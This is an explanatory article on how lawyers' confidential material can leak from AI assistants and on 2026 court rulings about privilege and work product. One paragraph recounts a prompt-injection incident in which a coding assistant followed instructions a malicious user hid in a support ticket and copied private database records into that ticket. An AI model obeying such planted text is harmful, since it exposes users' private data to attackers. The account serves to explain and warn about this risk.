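# Confidential information leaking from AI assistants through training and shared context

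## How a secret given to an AI assistant can escape

An AI assistant is a product that answers requests by running a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and Claude are the best known. People use assistants to draft contracts, summarize client files and test legal arguments, and so give them material they would otherwise show only to colleagues or lawyers. The provider is the company that runs the assistant and receives what users type. It usually serves many customers at once. A customer (engineers say "tenant") is a person or organization whose data the provider should keep separate from everyone else's. Whether a secret stays secret is partly an engineering question and partly a legal one, and the two answers can differ.

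Suppose a lawyer defending a company in a lawsuit writes the company a memo stating the most the company would pay to settle. The figure is a multiple of $1,000 from $0 to $9,999,000, so it has 10,000 possible values. The lawyer pastes the memo into an AI assistant and asks for a shorter version.

This secret has only 10,000 possible values, and even a partial leak does damage. An opponent who learns only the millions digit has narrowed the possibilities to 1,000. Anyone can list all 10,000 figures, so the client needs to hide which one belongs to this client in this dispute. A leaked figure is of little use to anyone who can't connect it to the case.

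### From the lawyer's screen to the provider's records

The lawyer's browser encrypts the memo before sending it, so anyone who intercepts the traffic gets scrambled data. The provider's servers then decrypt the memo because they need readable text to work with. The provider therefore has access to a query while processing it, according to *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege*, a 2026 report by the New York City Bar Association.

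Software on the server splits the memo into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. Anyone with the list that matches tokens to numbers can turn the numbers back into the memo. The tokens then become part of the model's context, which is all the text available to the model when it answers, including the provider's instructions, the conversation so far, any saved memories and any documents the product has retrieved.

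The model produces a reply by combining the context with its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. It calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the context and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

Answering a question does not change a model's weights. If the opposing lawyer opens an account an hour later and questions the same model, its weights are the same as if the memo had never existed. Assistants that appear to remember earlier conversations normally save text in a database and copy it into a later context, rather than changing the weights.

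After the reply, the provider may keep the conversation in a log. Weeks or months later, it may also select logged conversations for a training run. Training is a separate process from replying, and it changes the weights. For each token in the memo, the training program computes the probability the model assigned to it based on the preceding text, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. At the settlement figure, the adjustment makes the true digits more probable relative to the other 9,999 possibilities.

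A confidential memo that a lawyer gives to an AI assistant can escape from a stored log, from the weights of a model trained on the memo, or from servers and contexts that the lawyer shares with other people.

### The stored log

A conversation log holds a confidential memo word for word, usually tied to an account and a date. Many kinds of people might read the log, and none of them would have to extract the memo from a model.

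Some of the people who can read a conversation with an AI assistant work for the provider. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, to improve the model's answers. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information before they see a conversation, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. A settlement ceiling is not personal information in the usual sense, so a filter built to catch names and addresses could easily miss it. Two ChatGPT users have since sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled them about how private their conversations were (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

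An opponent in a lawsuit may get the chat log through the courts. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a teenager who sued four social media companies and told ChatGPT that his father expected him to receive a $1 million settlement. Defense attorneys put that message, along with more intimate ones, into the public record. The reporters found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years. That count must be low, because police and litigants need not present in court everything they collect. The transcripts in many of those cases came from searches of the users' own devices, as the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* also notes. An opponent who can search the lawyer's or client's laptop needs nothing from the provider, so the log can be exposed even if the provider is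 willing to resist a subpoena.

A lawsuit that doesn't involve the user can also give outsiders access to the log. In the *New York Times* copyright suit against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to give the plaintiffs access to 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a partisan account from the side that lost on this point, describes how the company masked private information and restricted copying before it complied. The court considered anonymization a sufficient safeguard and held that the relevance of the logs outweighed the risks, according to Notebookcheck's *Court ruling against OpenAI* (2026). Masking would protect the settlement memo only to the extent that it kept readers from connecting the figure to the dispute. A memo that describes the accident, the injuries and the trial date may identify the case even if all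 names are removed.

Intruders can obtain chats without a court order, and sometimes without any skill, because a provider has left its data open to the public internet. In January 2025 security researchers found an exposed database belonging to the Chinese provider DeepSeek, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat histories and secret keys. A month later a breach at OmniGPT, a smaller service, compromised over 34 million user messages. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) includes both incidents in a survey of how language model products expose personal data. In 2026 the AI platform 302.ai left 17.6 million files open, including private chats and business documents, according to *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026). *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that more than 144,000 of the files were chat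 logs, although nobody had confirmed that anyone malicious took them. The owner of an exposed file may never learn whether someone copied it.

The lawyer may never have heard of the company that loses the log. Many assistants pass requests to other firms that run their models. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reported that a security incident at one such firm, Fireworks AI, exposed some conversations between users and the assistant in Notion, a program for notes and shared documents. Mireshghallah and Li add that developers who build apps on OpenAI's models have been able to get free usage by sharing their users' traffic with OpenAI, an arrangement those users have little chance of discovering.

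Other users can also gain access to stored conversations when the software that separates accounts fails. In July 2025, TechCrunch reported that a flaw in Meta AI had let people view other users' prompts and the replies to them. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) describes a more elaborate flaw, which affected ChatGPT until October 26, 2026. An attacker made a public chat containing a chart and sent the victim the link. To draw the chart, ChatGPT's website loaded a mathematics library that accepted commands without proper checks, which let the attacker run code inside the victim's logged-in session. The code could copy all the victim's private messages to an outside server. The researchers who found the flaw demonstrated it only on their own accounts, and no theft is known. Users can also expose their own conversations without realizing it. More than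 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's assistant, became publicly searchable after users pressed a button to share them.

### The trained weights

If the provider trains a new model on the memo, anyone with an account, including the opposing lawyer, can question that model about it. If the provider publishes the weights, anyone can download them and experiment in private. A court order adds little to this risk, because a party with the power to demand documents would ask for the conversation log instead. Deleting the conversation later does not reverse the training.

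Documents are hard to recover from a model's weights. The danger is memorization, in which the weights store particular training text in a way that lets someone recover a near-exact copy. The New York City Bar Association considers this very unlikely for a privileged memo. Models tend to retain passages that occur many times in their training data, whereas a text that occurs once has a tiny effect spread over billions of weights. The association adds that a memorized fragment includes no record of who supplied it, when or in what context.

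Both points are weaker than they seem for the settlement memo. A lawyer who works on the same memo in several conversations creates several copies, any of which the provider might select for training, so text unique to the memo may still appear more than once in the training data. And the fragment needs no label showing who typed it if the memo itself names the client. An opponent wants the client's name and the figure together, and both may well be in the same sentence.

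The risk also depends on the stage of training. Mireshghallah and Li agree that the danger from pretraining, the first and largest stage, is overrated, particularly for text that appears fewer than four times. They are more worried about fine-tuning, the later and smaller rounds of training that shape a finished model's behavior. Fine-tuning favors memorization because it uses less data, often passes over it several times and comes last. It also commonly includes material from users. The association's argument that a document is diluted in an enormous body of text therefore fits pretraining better than fine-tuning, where a customer's conversation is more likely to enter. Neither work reports an experiment on a document like this memo, so the probability that a model would memorize it still has to be measured.

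An opponent also has to recognize the right answer, because a model asked for the client's ceiling may make up a plausible figure. A blind guess has one chance in 10,000 of being right if all values are equally likely, and a better chance in practice, since people tend to choose round numbers. The model's figures are informative only if they are right more often than such guesses.

### Servers and contexts shared with others

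The memo can also leak while the assistant is running, even if the provider keeps no logs and does no training. Providers run many customers' requests on the same machines because dedicated hardware would cost more, and they rely on software to keep the requests apart. A fault in that software could deliver one customer's text to another. Even without a fault, the text may leak through a side channel, an indirect signal such as response time or message size that reveals hidden data. One source of such signals is the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that a server can skip work on text it has already processed. Other customers on the same server and whoever operates the hardware could exploit these signals, and anyone who can watch the network traffic could exploit those such as message size. Because the secret has a small range of possible values, an attacker who can only check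 guesses needs at most 10,000 checks to find the figure.

A secret can also escape in a more ordinary way, through shared context. A law firm may connect its assistant to a common document store, and the software retrieves whatever seems relevant to a question and adds it to the context. If a colleague on an unrelated matter asks what the firm's clients usually pay to settle, the software may retrieve the memo, and the answer may include the figure. The model can reveal the figure without having memorized it, because the full text of the memo is in the context. The person who learns the secret may be a colleague, a member of an allied firm using the same workspace or, if the product has a memory feature, the next person to use the account.

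An outsider can obtain confidential information by putting instructions in text that the assistant will process. Mireshghallah and Li recount an incident in which a malicious user wrote instructions into a support ticket. A coding assistant with broad access to the company's database followed them and copied private data into the same ticket, where the attacker could read it. A lawyer's AI assistant that can open incoming email and send replies has the same combination of abilities.

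Leakage through shared context is the least studied route. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on privacy and machine learning published from 2016 to 2025, and found that 48.4 percent dealt with leakage of training data and 2.0 percent with leakage through a model's context and tools. They were arguing that the field has its priorities wrong, and other people might draw the categories differently, but a gap that wide would remain even if the categories changed considerably. The scarcity of published tests on shared contexts therefore doesn't show that they are safe.

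### Secrecy and legal protection

Information is confidential, in the ordinary sense, when only the people meant to have it do. Several narrower legal rules protect the memo in different ways.

In the United States, lawyers have a professional duty of confidentiality under Rule 1.6 of the rules of professional conduct, which each state adopts in its own version. The duty covers all information relating to the representation of a client, whatever its source, and it applies at all times, including when a lawyer types into an AI assistant. Attorney-client privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications between client and lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice. Work product is material prepared for litigation, which an opponent can obtain only in limited circumstances. The official comment to Rule 1.6, in the version the North Dakota Courts publish, lists the duty, the privilege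 and work product protection as separate bodies of law and limits the last two to judicial and other proceedings.

The settlement memo falls under all three. The duty of confidentiality forbids the client's lawyer from revealing the ceiling in conversation with the opposing lawyer, and the privilege and work product rules let the lawyer refuse a formal demand for the memo. The duty also covers facts that no privilege would protect, such as something about the client's finances that the lawyer learned from a banker. Pasting material into an assistant can therefore breach the duty even when no privilege is at stake, though ethics authorities have long let lawyers keep client files with cloud services if they take reasonable precautions.

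Waiver is the loss of a legal protection, usually by disclosing the protected material. According to the New York City Bar Association, courts find waiver of attorney-client privilege more readily than waiver of work product protection. Disclosure to almost any outsider can waive the privilege, and the waiver may extend to every communication on the same subject. Work product protection generally survives unless the disclosure goes to an adversary or is likely to reach one.

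Because waiver depends on how the holder treated the material, the memo can lose protection even if no outsider has read it. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge denied privilege to a defendant's conversations with Claude partly because of what the provider's privacy policy allowed. Suppose the lawyer pastes the memo into a consumer account with similar terms, and no employee, contractor or thief opens the log. If the opponent finds out that the lawyer used the assistant and successfully argues waiver, the court can order the lawyer to hand over the memo from the firm's own files. The opponent would then be the first outsider to read it.

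If an intruder copies the log from a provider that the lawyer chose with care, the privilege may well survive, because waiver generally requires that the holder exposed the material on purpose or without appropriate care. The client can then ask a judge to keep the memo out of evidence. But the opponent may already know the most the client would pay to settle, and no ruling on evidence will bring the next settlement demand below that amount.

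## Deciding whether using an assistant waives privilege

A memo usually stays privileged if a thief copies it from a carefully chosen provider, because the client never meant to expose it. But a user who types the memo into an assistant does so on purpose. American courts first ruled in February 2026 on whether this waives privilege, and they have disagreed since.

Federal courts in New York apply attorney-client privilege to a communication between a client and a lawyer if the two intended to keep it confidential and did so, and if its purpose was to obtain or give legal advice. They apply this test narrowly because privilege keeps relevant evidence out of court. A claim can fail because the communication never met the test or because the holder later waived the privilege. The settlement memo was privileged from the moment the lawyer sent it to the client, so it can lose that protection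 only through waiver. A conversation with an assistant about the memo is a new communication and has to meet the test on its own.

Work product protection has its own test. In federal civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure protects documents that a party or its representative prepares for litigation, and it gives extra protection to the mental impressions of lawyers and other representatives. The memo qualifies for both levels of protection. Work product protection is also harder to waive than privilege. Privilege protects confidentiality, which is lost by telling almost any outsider. Work product protection is meant to stop one side from taking advantage of the other's preparation, so what usually matters is whether an adversary is likely to get the material. Much of the disagreement between the courts arises because an assistant's provider is an outsider but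 hardly ever the adversary.

### United States v. Heppner

Prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a subpoena and hiring lawyers, he used Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to write reports on the defenses he might raise. Some of what he typed had come from his lawyers, and he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work product protection covered them.

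Rakoff found at least two of the three elements of privilege missing, and perhaps all three. Claude is not a lawyer, which Rakoff considered enough to reject the claim. Some commentators had argued that typing into Claude is more like using an online word processor than talking to someone. Rakoff replied that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either, and that recognized privileges require "a trusting human relationship," which nobody can have with Claude.

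The conversations were not confidential either. Under the privacy policy then in force, Anthropic collected users' prompts and Claude's replies and used both for training. It also reserved the right to disclose data to third parties, including government regulators, and could do so in connection with a lawsuit even without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. He added that another company's involvement was not his only reason.

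Rakoff found the third element, the purpose of the communication, harder to decide. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them, but conceded that they had not told him to. Rakoff therefore asked whether Heppner had sought legal advice from Claude itself, and noted Claude's disclaimer that it does not give any. Heppner's later handing of the reports to his lawyers did not change the result, because giving a lawyer an unprivileged document does not make it privileged.

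Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a trained professional acting as a lawyer's agent. He was referring to *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 appeals court decision about an accountant who worked for a law firm. Lawyers cite *Kovel* for the rule that a third party's involvement can leave privilege intact if it is reasonably necessary for legal advice and the lawyer directs and supervises it. Rakoff did not have to decide whether an assistant could qualify.

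The third footnote is the most important passage for someone whose memo is already privileged. Heppner's lawyers had suggested that the documents were privileged because they contained information the lawyers had given him. Rakoff answered that even if some of that information was privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, just as if he had told any other third party. He cited the privacy policy as a further reason. The main text had rejected the claim that the documents were privileged in the first place, but the footnote would remove privilege from information that already had it. Other judges may give the footnote little weight because it briefly answers a point the lawyers barely argued, but an opponent who wants the settlement memo would quote it first.

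Rakoff rejected the work product claim because Heppner had prepared the reports on his own, not because he had waived protection. Rakoff followed decisions of his appeals court, the Second Circuit, that protect material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel." Heppner's lawyers conceded that the reports had affected their strategy but did not reflect it when he wrote them. Summaries of the case often miss this distinction. The law firm Foley, for instance, presents *Heppner* as a ruling that sharing material with AI waives work product protection, which Rakoff never held. The error matters because the settlement memo, unlike Heppner's reports, is a lawyer's own work and easily meets the Second Circuit's test.

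### Rulings that protected the user

On February 10, 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision, federal Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself in an employment suit, used ChatGPT to help draft her papers. The defendants demanded all documents and information about her use of AI. The law firm Proskauer recounts that Patti called the demand a "fishing expedition" and refused it. He held that work product protection covered a party preparing her own case, and that Warner had not waived it, because ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons" and she had disclosed nothing to an adversary. He also agreed with her that the defendants' theory would eliminate the protection for work drafted in nearly any modern program.

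A magistrate judge in Colorado gave fuller reasons seven weeks later in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026). Archie Morgan, who was also suing an employer without a lawyer, had apparently put some of the company's confidential documents into an AI tool, and the company wanted to know which tool. The judge began with the text of Rule 26(b)(3), which refers to material prepared by a "party" and does not require a lawyer's involvement. The committee that amended the rule in 1970 had meant to extend protection beyond lawyers' work. On waiver, she found it "highly unlikely" that text typed into an assistant would reach an adversary unless legal process compelled it. That seems right for most users, since even the 20 million ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had to disclose in the *New York Times* lawsuit went to litigants in an unrelated dispute.

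The judge still required Morgan to name the tool, since he had not explained how its name would reveal his strategy. She also restricted the use of such tools on the company's confidential material. But she declined to follow *Heppner*. She wrote that it was a criminal case and that Heppner had acted independently of his lawyer, whereas a litigant without a lawyer is both party and advocate.

In June a Texas state court extended the same reasoning to a company. *Tate Group v. Legacy* concerned an executive's ChatGPT conversations about his company's lawsuit. Judge Grant Dorfman read them privately, agreed with *Warner* and *Morgan*, expressly disagreed with *Heppner*, and protected most of the pages under Texas's broad work product rule. Minerva26's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the executive still had to identify every document from the case that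 he had fed into the tool. Texas Lawbook cautions that the ruling is a non-final minute entry, a short note in the court's record, so it indicates how this court thinks but does not settle Texas law.

The next day, in *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York state court blocked a subpoena that an opponent had served directly on OpenAI for the ChatGPT account of a defendant who had no lawyer. The court extended work product protection to records held by the provider, not only to copies on the user's own computer. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* (2026) counts *Assini* and *Tate* as the first reasoned decisions on whether an opponent can discover such logs, which is wrong given *Warner* and *Morgan*.

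### Why the rulings differ

Much of the conflict between these rulings comes from differences in which protection each person claimed. Heppner claimed both attorney-client privilege and work product protection. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* points out that the Michigan judge did not rule on privilege, because work product protection was enough. Morgan's case and the Texas ruling were also decided on work product. None of these rulings held that a privileged document stays privileged after someone types it into a consumer assistant. A judge could therefore consistently agree with Rakoff about privilege and with the Michigan court about work product.

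The facts explain some of the remaining differences between the rulings. Heppner had lawyers but bypassed them, while Warner and Morgan represented themselves. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, a survey of at least eight rulings from the first half of 2026, calls this the critical distinction, more important than whether a case is civil or criminal. *Tate* does not fit this distinction easily. The user was an executive, and a company normally cannot appear in court without a lawyer, so he was not both party and advocate as Morgan was. The wording of the Texas rule explains the result better.

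The governing law differed too. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) defend Rakoff's ruling in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*. They argue that he would have had to distinguish or depart from Second Circuit precedent to protect work that no lawyer had requested. The New York City Bar Association doubts that the criminal setting should matter so much, because the federal criminal rule on discovery also covers documents that a defendant makes. Rakoff had found that rule inapplicable because it limits what prosecutors can request from a defendant before trial, and agents had seized these documents under a search warrant.

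The most general disagreement is over whether an assistant is more like a person or a tool. The New York City Bar Association believes that each court's choice between the two largely determined its answer. Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded an AI company that serves courts, similarly argue that in *Heppner*, Rakoff made the answer inevitable by treating Claude as a conversational partner and asking whether that partner was a lawyer. They think he should have asked whether the underlying information was privileged, and then whether processing it with a computer program waived the privilege.

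Calling the assistant a tool does not always help the user, so the framing decides less than its critics suppose. In a Massachusetts case, *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*, a businessman who had a lawyer in the transaction sent documents to his romantic partner, who put them into ChatGPT and had it draft a reply to a letter about a possible default. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney*, the judge wrote that "AI is a tool not a person" and reached the opposite conclusion to the Michigan court's. The judge reasoned that a tool has no mental impressions, so its output does not reveal those of a lawyer or other representative. The judge ordered disclosure, partly because neither the partner nor ChatGPT counted as the businessman's representative.

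McCormack and Klapper also offer a test that avoids the metaphor. As Langan and colleagues summarize it, privilege should be lost only if using the technology creates the dangers that the rule about outsiders exists to prevent: that the recipient might testify, have to produce the material, or choose to pass it on. Claude cannot testify or choose to pass the material on, so on this view there is no disclosure.

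Langan and colleagues reply that the test may not rescue Heppner. When a provider trains on conversations, there is some risk that a later model will reproduce them, and they think it is hard to call that risk zero, even if it is small. An assistant with a memory feature might also be made to reproduce what a user told it earlier. A simpler reply, which does not depend on what the model can do, is that Anthropic is a company with employees who can testify. It can also be subpoenaed, and its policy allowed it to disclose data without a subpoena. Rakoff's footnote names both Claude and Anthropic as recipients. If the company keeps a log, all three dangers exist even if the model is only a tool.

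That reply also applies to Google, which holds the email of millions of lawyers and clients. The dispute is therefore about why an email provider does not count as an outsider and whether the same reasons apply to an assistant's provider.

### Email, cloud storage and the third-party doctrine

The New York City Bar Association argues that if a provider's standard terms were enough to defeat confidentiality, much ordinary legal correspondence would lose its privilege too. Lawyers have sent privileged messages through commercial email services for decades, and the City Bar compared the privacy policies of several large technology companies and found that they all reserve similar rights. Microsoft, for example, may disclose the contents of Outlook.com emails and private files stored in OneDrive if it believes in good faith that the law requires it. The American Bar Association nevertheless advised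 in 2017 that lawyers may use such services if they make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized access, and it extended the advice to generative AI in 2024.

It adds that a privacy policy is mostly a legally required notice of how a company handles personal data. A user who receives one has not necessarily agreed to share a legal strategy. Waiver should depend on who could really get the material and how carefully the user behaved, not on a remote possibility of access that an honest company has mentioned.

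The City Bar also draws on constitutional law. In 1970s cases about bank records and dialed telephone numbers, the Supreme Court developed the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lost Fourth Amendment protection against government searches for information they had voluntarily given to a business. Courts have since narrowed the doctrine. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to obtain the contents of email from a provider, even though the provider can access them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for the location history that mobile phone companies collect. Dominguez Braswell relied on both decisions in Morgan's case and asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had forfeited all rights to confidentiality. She thought the case for privacy was arguably stronger for AI,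 because assistants encourage people to confide in them.

These arguments are good reasons not to treat every use of an online service as waiver, but they help someone in Heppner's position less. *Warshak* and *Carpenter* are about when the government must get a warrant, and the agents who seized Heppner's documents had one, which he did not challenge. The Fourth Amendment also protects many things that no privilege covers. Police need a warrant to take a diary from a desk drawer, but its owner may still have to hand it over in a lawsuit. The City Bar argues that privilege should never protect less than the constitutional cases do, which is hard to reconcile with how much narrower privilege is. Dominguez Braswell was more cautious and called the Fourth Amendment a "wholly different legal framework" that offers a useful principle.

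The comparison with email also has limits. When a client emails a lawyer, the email company carries a message between two people whose relationship the law protects. Heppner was talking only to Claude, so he would have lost on the first ground even if his account had been as private as email. Training is another difference, because a model trained on conversations may reproduce them for someone else. Langan and colleagues accept that AI and cloud services have similar terms, but they object that McCormack and Klapper, who also rely on the comparison, do not fully address whether Microsoft's or Google's use of customers' content to improve products carries any such risk. The City Bar concedes that rules made for storage and email may be an imperfect guide to a service whose purpose is to engage with the content.

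The comparison works much better for the settlement memo. The memo went from a lawyer to a client and was privileged before any assistant processed it, so Rakoff's point that Claude is not a lawyer does not affect it. A lawyer who asks an assistant to shorten it is doing something close to editing it in an online word processor. That leaves an opponent with the argument about confidentiality and the footnote. The City Bar's criticisms are strongest on those two points, but it admits that wins like Warner's, which concerned work product, may not carry over to privilege.

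It also admits that waiver usually depends on whether information was disclosed, not on whether the recipient can later remember or repeat it. This weakens one of its arguments, that an assistant discloses nothing meaningful because its model is very unlikely to memorize a single user's text.

### Later American rulings and an English warning

Baker Donelson found no appellate review of any of the decisions in its survey, so none of them binds another court. A more senior trial judge has since reviewed one of them. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, an environmental group hired the historian Naomi Oreskes as an expert witness, and her team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to select which of the oil company's documents she should examine. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the group to disclose the team's prompts because an expert's methods are open to examination. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts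 Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in full in November. He added as a second reason that the prompts used to choose her documents are part of the basis for her opinions, which federal rules require an expert's report to disclose. The group could not hand over every prompt because it had not stored the experimental ones.

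Nobody in that case had to show waiver, because a testifying expert must disclose information that the client's lawyer could withhold. If the expert's team includes the lawyer's settlement memo in a prompt, the opponent may be entitled to see the memo, however secure the assistant is.

A December 2, 2026 decision may influence how courts think about disclosure, although it interpreted a protective order (a court's instructions for handling an opponent's confidential documents). Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, describes a trademark suit in which Alan Tillman, a defendant without a lawyer, let OpenAI's Codex program work on a folder that included Airbnb's confidential files. Tillman insisted that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. The magistrate judge held that giving the program access to the files was the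 same as submitting them to it. The judge based this ruling on the order's wording, so a judge considering waiver might decide differently. Still, a lawyer whose assistant can open a folder of client files would be unwise to rely on not having uploaded them.

An English tribunal has warned that using an assistant can waive privilege, but there is no English decision about a client who lost privilege this way. The warning came in *Munir*, where the Upper Tribunal was dealing with lawyers who had cited cases that did not exist. Linklaters' *A waiver of privilege* quotes the tribunal as saying that a lawyer who uploads confidential documents to ChatGPT, which it called an open-source tool, puts them "on the internet in the public domain" and waives privilege. The tribunal reached this view independently of *Heppner*. Its decision was published two days after Rakoff's memorandum but was made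 earlier, on November 17, 2025, according to the Law Gazette. Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* (2026) identifies the warning as the first comment on the question by an English court or tribunal.

The sentence describes the technology poorly. ChatGPT is a private company's hosted service, as Spencer West notes. It is not open-source, which would mean that anyone could inspect and reuse its code. Conversations with it go into the company's records, and the public cannot look them up unless something goes wrong or the user shares them. The barrister Peter Fields argues in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* that what actually happens to an uploaded document should change how lawyers read *Munir*. The tribunal allowed for a different result with what it called closed tools, which protect the confidentiality of uploads, as Slaughter and May's *Privilege and AI hallucinations* explains.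 English lawyers should still take the warning seriously, because the tribunal also said that uploading confidential documents to a tool like ChatGPT might justify a referral to the solicitors' regulator.

### The settlement memo in four situations

Suppose the client's chief executive, on her own initiative, pastes the memo into a personal consumer account and asks whether the ceiling is too high. If the account's terms are like those in *Heppner*, a court in New York would probably find that her conversation is not privileged. The footnote also gives the opponent a good argument that she waived the privilege in the memo, if she has authority to waive it for the company. The memo should still have work product protection, because a lawyer prepared it for the lawsuit and the provider is not the adversary. Her conversation has a better claim to that protection than Heppner's reports had, because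 it contains her lawyer's strategy, but a court that followed *Shealy* might still order her to produce the assistant's reply.

The opponent could therefore win the argument about privilege and still not learn the ceiling. The greater harm might be the disclosure of other documents. If the court extends the waiver to the whole subject, the opponent could obtain legal advice given before anyone expected a lawsuit, because work product protection doesn't cover it.

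The executive's position improves if the lawyer asked her to use the assistant, say to turn the memo into a list of questions for their next meeting. The request answers Rakoff's objection about purpose and provides the lawyer's involvement that Heppner's work product claim lacked. The lawyer could also argue under *Kovel* that the assistant acted as an agent. But the request does not change the terms of her account with the provider. An accountant hired by a lawyer to help with a case is expected to keep the client's secrets, while a provider that may train on the conversation has made no comparable promise. The lawyer would also have to show that the assistant was reasonably necessary for the advice, which is easier for an accountant who explains complicated books than for a program that shortens a memo. Until a court decides such a case, a lawyer would be rash to rely on the hedged remark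 in *Heppner*.

A lawyer is in the best position when using an enterprise account, a business subscription whose contract forbids training on the memo and restricts disclosure. Most of the facts Rakoff cited against confidentiality are then absent, and work product protection is about as secure as it can be. The New York City Bar Association said in June 2026 that no court had resolved whether such contracts change the result, but that the reasoning in *Heppner* suggested that they would.

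JD Supra's *Still in the Blast Zone* is more pessimistic. It argues that if an assistant counts as a third party, an employee who uses a public one destroys privilege even under an agreement that bars training and limits disclosure. Rakoff's opinion supports both readings. In the main text he wrote that using a third-party platform was not the only reason confidentiality failed, which implies that better terms could matter. In the footnote he treated the sharing as sufficient and the privacy policy as an additional reason. The reading that better terms could matter is more likely to prevail, because the other would make it hard to explain why lawyers may store client files with a cloud company. A lawyer should keep a copy of the contract that applied when the assistant was used, since the argument will depend on it.

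A litigant without a lawyer has no attorney-client privilege. In *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, a woman representing herself kept ChatGPT open during her deposition. When the other side asked whether she was entering their questions into ChatGPT, she invoked the privilege, and the judge reminded her that she had none. If she had used a consumer account to enter the most she would pay to settle, *Warner* and *Morgan* would still protect that figure as work product in a federal civil case, at least where judges find those decisions persuasive.

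The strength of that protection is less certain. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* reads *Warner* as granting the special protection for opinions and mental impressions. Dominguez Braswell, however, reserved that protection for lawyers and other representatives and gave a party's own thoughts only ordinary protection. The litigant may also have to name the assistant and list any of the opponent's documents she gave it. If she is defending herself against criminal charges in New York, she would have to persuade a judge that the Second Circuit's phrase "by or at the behest of counsel" can include someone without counsel.

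## Sharing privileged material with allies through an assistant

Two companies sued by the same plaintiff can save money by pooling research, and they may want to make a joint settlement offer. But each has its own lawyer and counts as an outsider to the other, so showing a co-defendant a privileged memo would normally waive the privilege. The common-interest rule is an exception that lets parties with a shared legal interest exchange privileged material without waiving the privilege.

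Allies can now share privileged material in an AI workspace, where several firms upload documents and ask one assistant about them. Quinn Emanuel's *A Tool-Based Framework* (2026) surveys *Heppner*, *Warner* and *Morgan*, none of which applies the common-interest rule. Anyone deciding how the rule applies to a shared workspace therefore has to infer the answer from older cases about meetings, accountants and paper files.

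### What the common-interest rule requires

Among older cases, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Schwimmer* (1989) is the closest to a shared workspace. Martin Schwimmer and Mario Renda had earned undisclosed commissions by investing union benefit plans' money. When the government began to investigate, each man hired lawyers, and the lawyers agreed to cooperate with each other. Renda's lawyer hired an accountant, Ralph Glickman, to analyze the transactions for both men, and Schwimmer's lawyer told Schwimmer to speak freely with Glickman. Renda later pleaded guilty and agreed to testify, and Glickman gave his worksheets to the prosecutors. The court held that the information Schwimmer had given Glickman was privileged and ordered a hearing on whether the prosecution had used it.

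According to the Second Circuit, the rule covers communications made in the course of a joint effort that the parties and their lawyers have already agreed on. The communication must be intended to further that effort, and the client must make it in confidence. The party claiming the protection must prove every element.

Sharing a document cannot make it privileged. The Delaware Bankruptcy Court has explained that the doctrine applies only if an underlying privilege exists. The settlement memo meets that requirement. Under *Heppner*, a report that an executive produced alone with a consumer assistant would not, even if the executive then uploaded it to a workspace shared with lawyers.

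The allies' shared interest must be legal, though courts disagree about how closely their interests must match. *In re Teleglobe*, a 2007 decision of the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, describes the range of views. A leading 1974 decision required identical legal interests. Section 76 of the *Restatement (Third) of the Law Governing Lawyers*, an influential summary of American law, allows the interest to be legal, factual or strategic and doesn't require the allies' interests to match entirely. The Third Circuit thought allies must share at least a substantially similar legal interest. It described the rule only as background, because the rule is for clients with separate lawyers and the companies in *Teleglobe* had used the same ones. Other courts may therefore give its account less weight.

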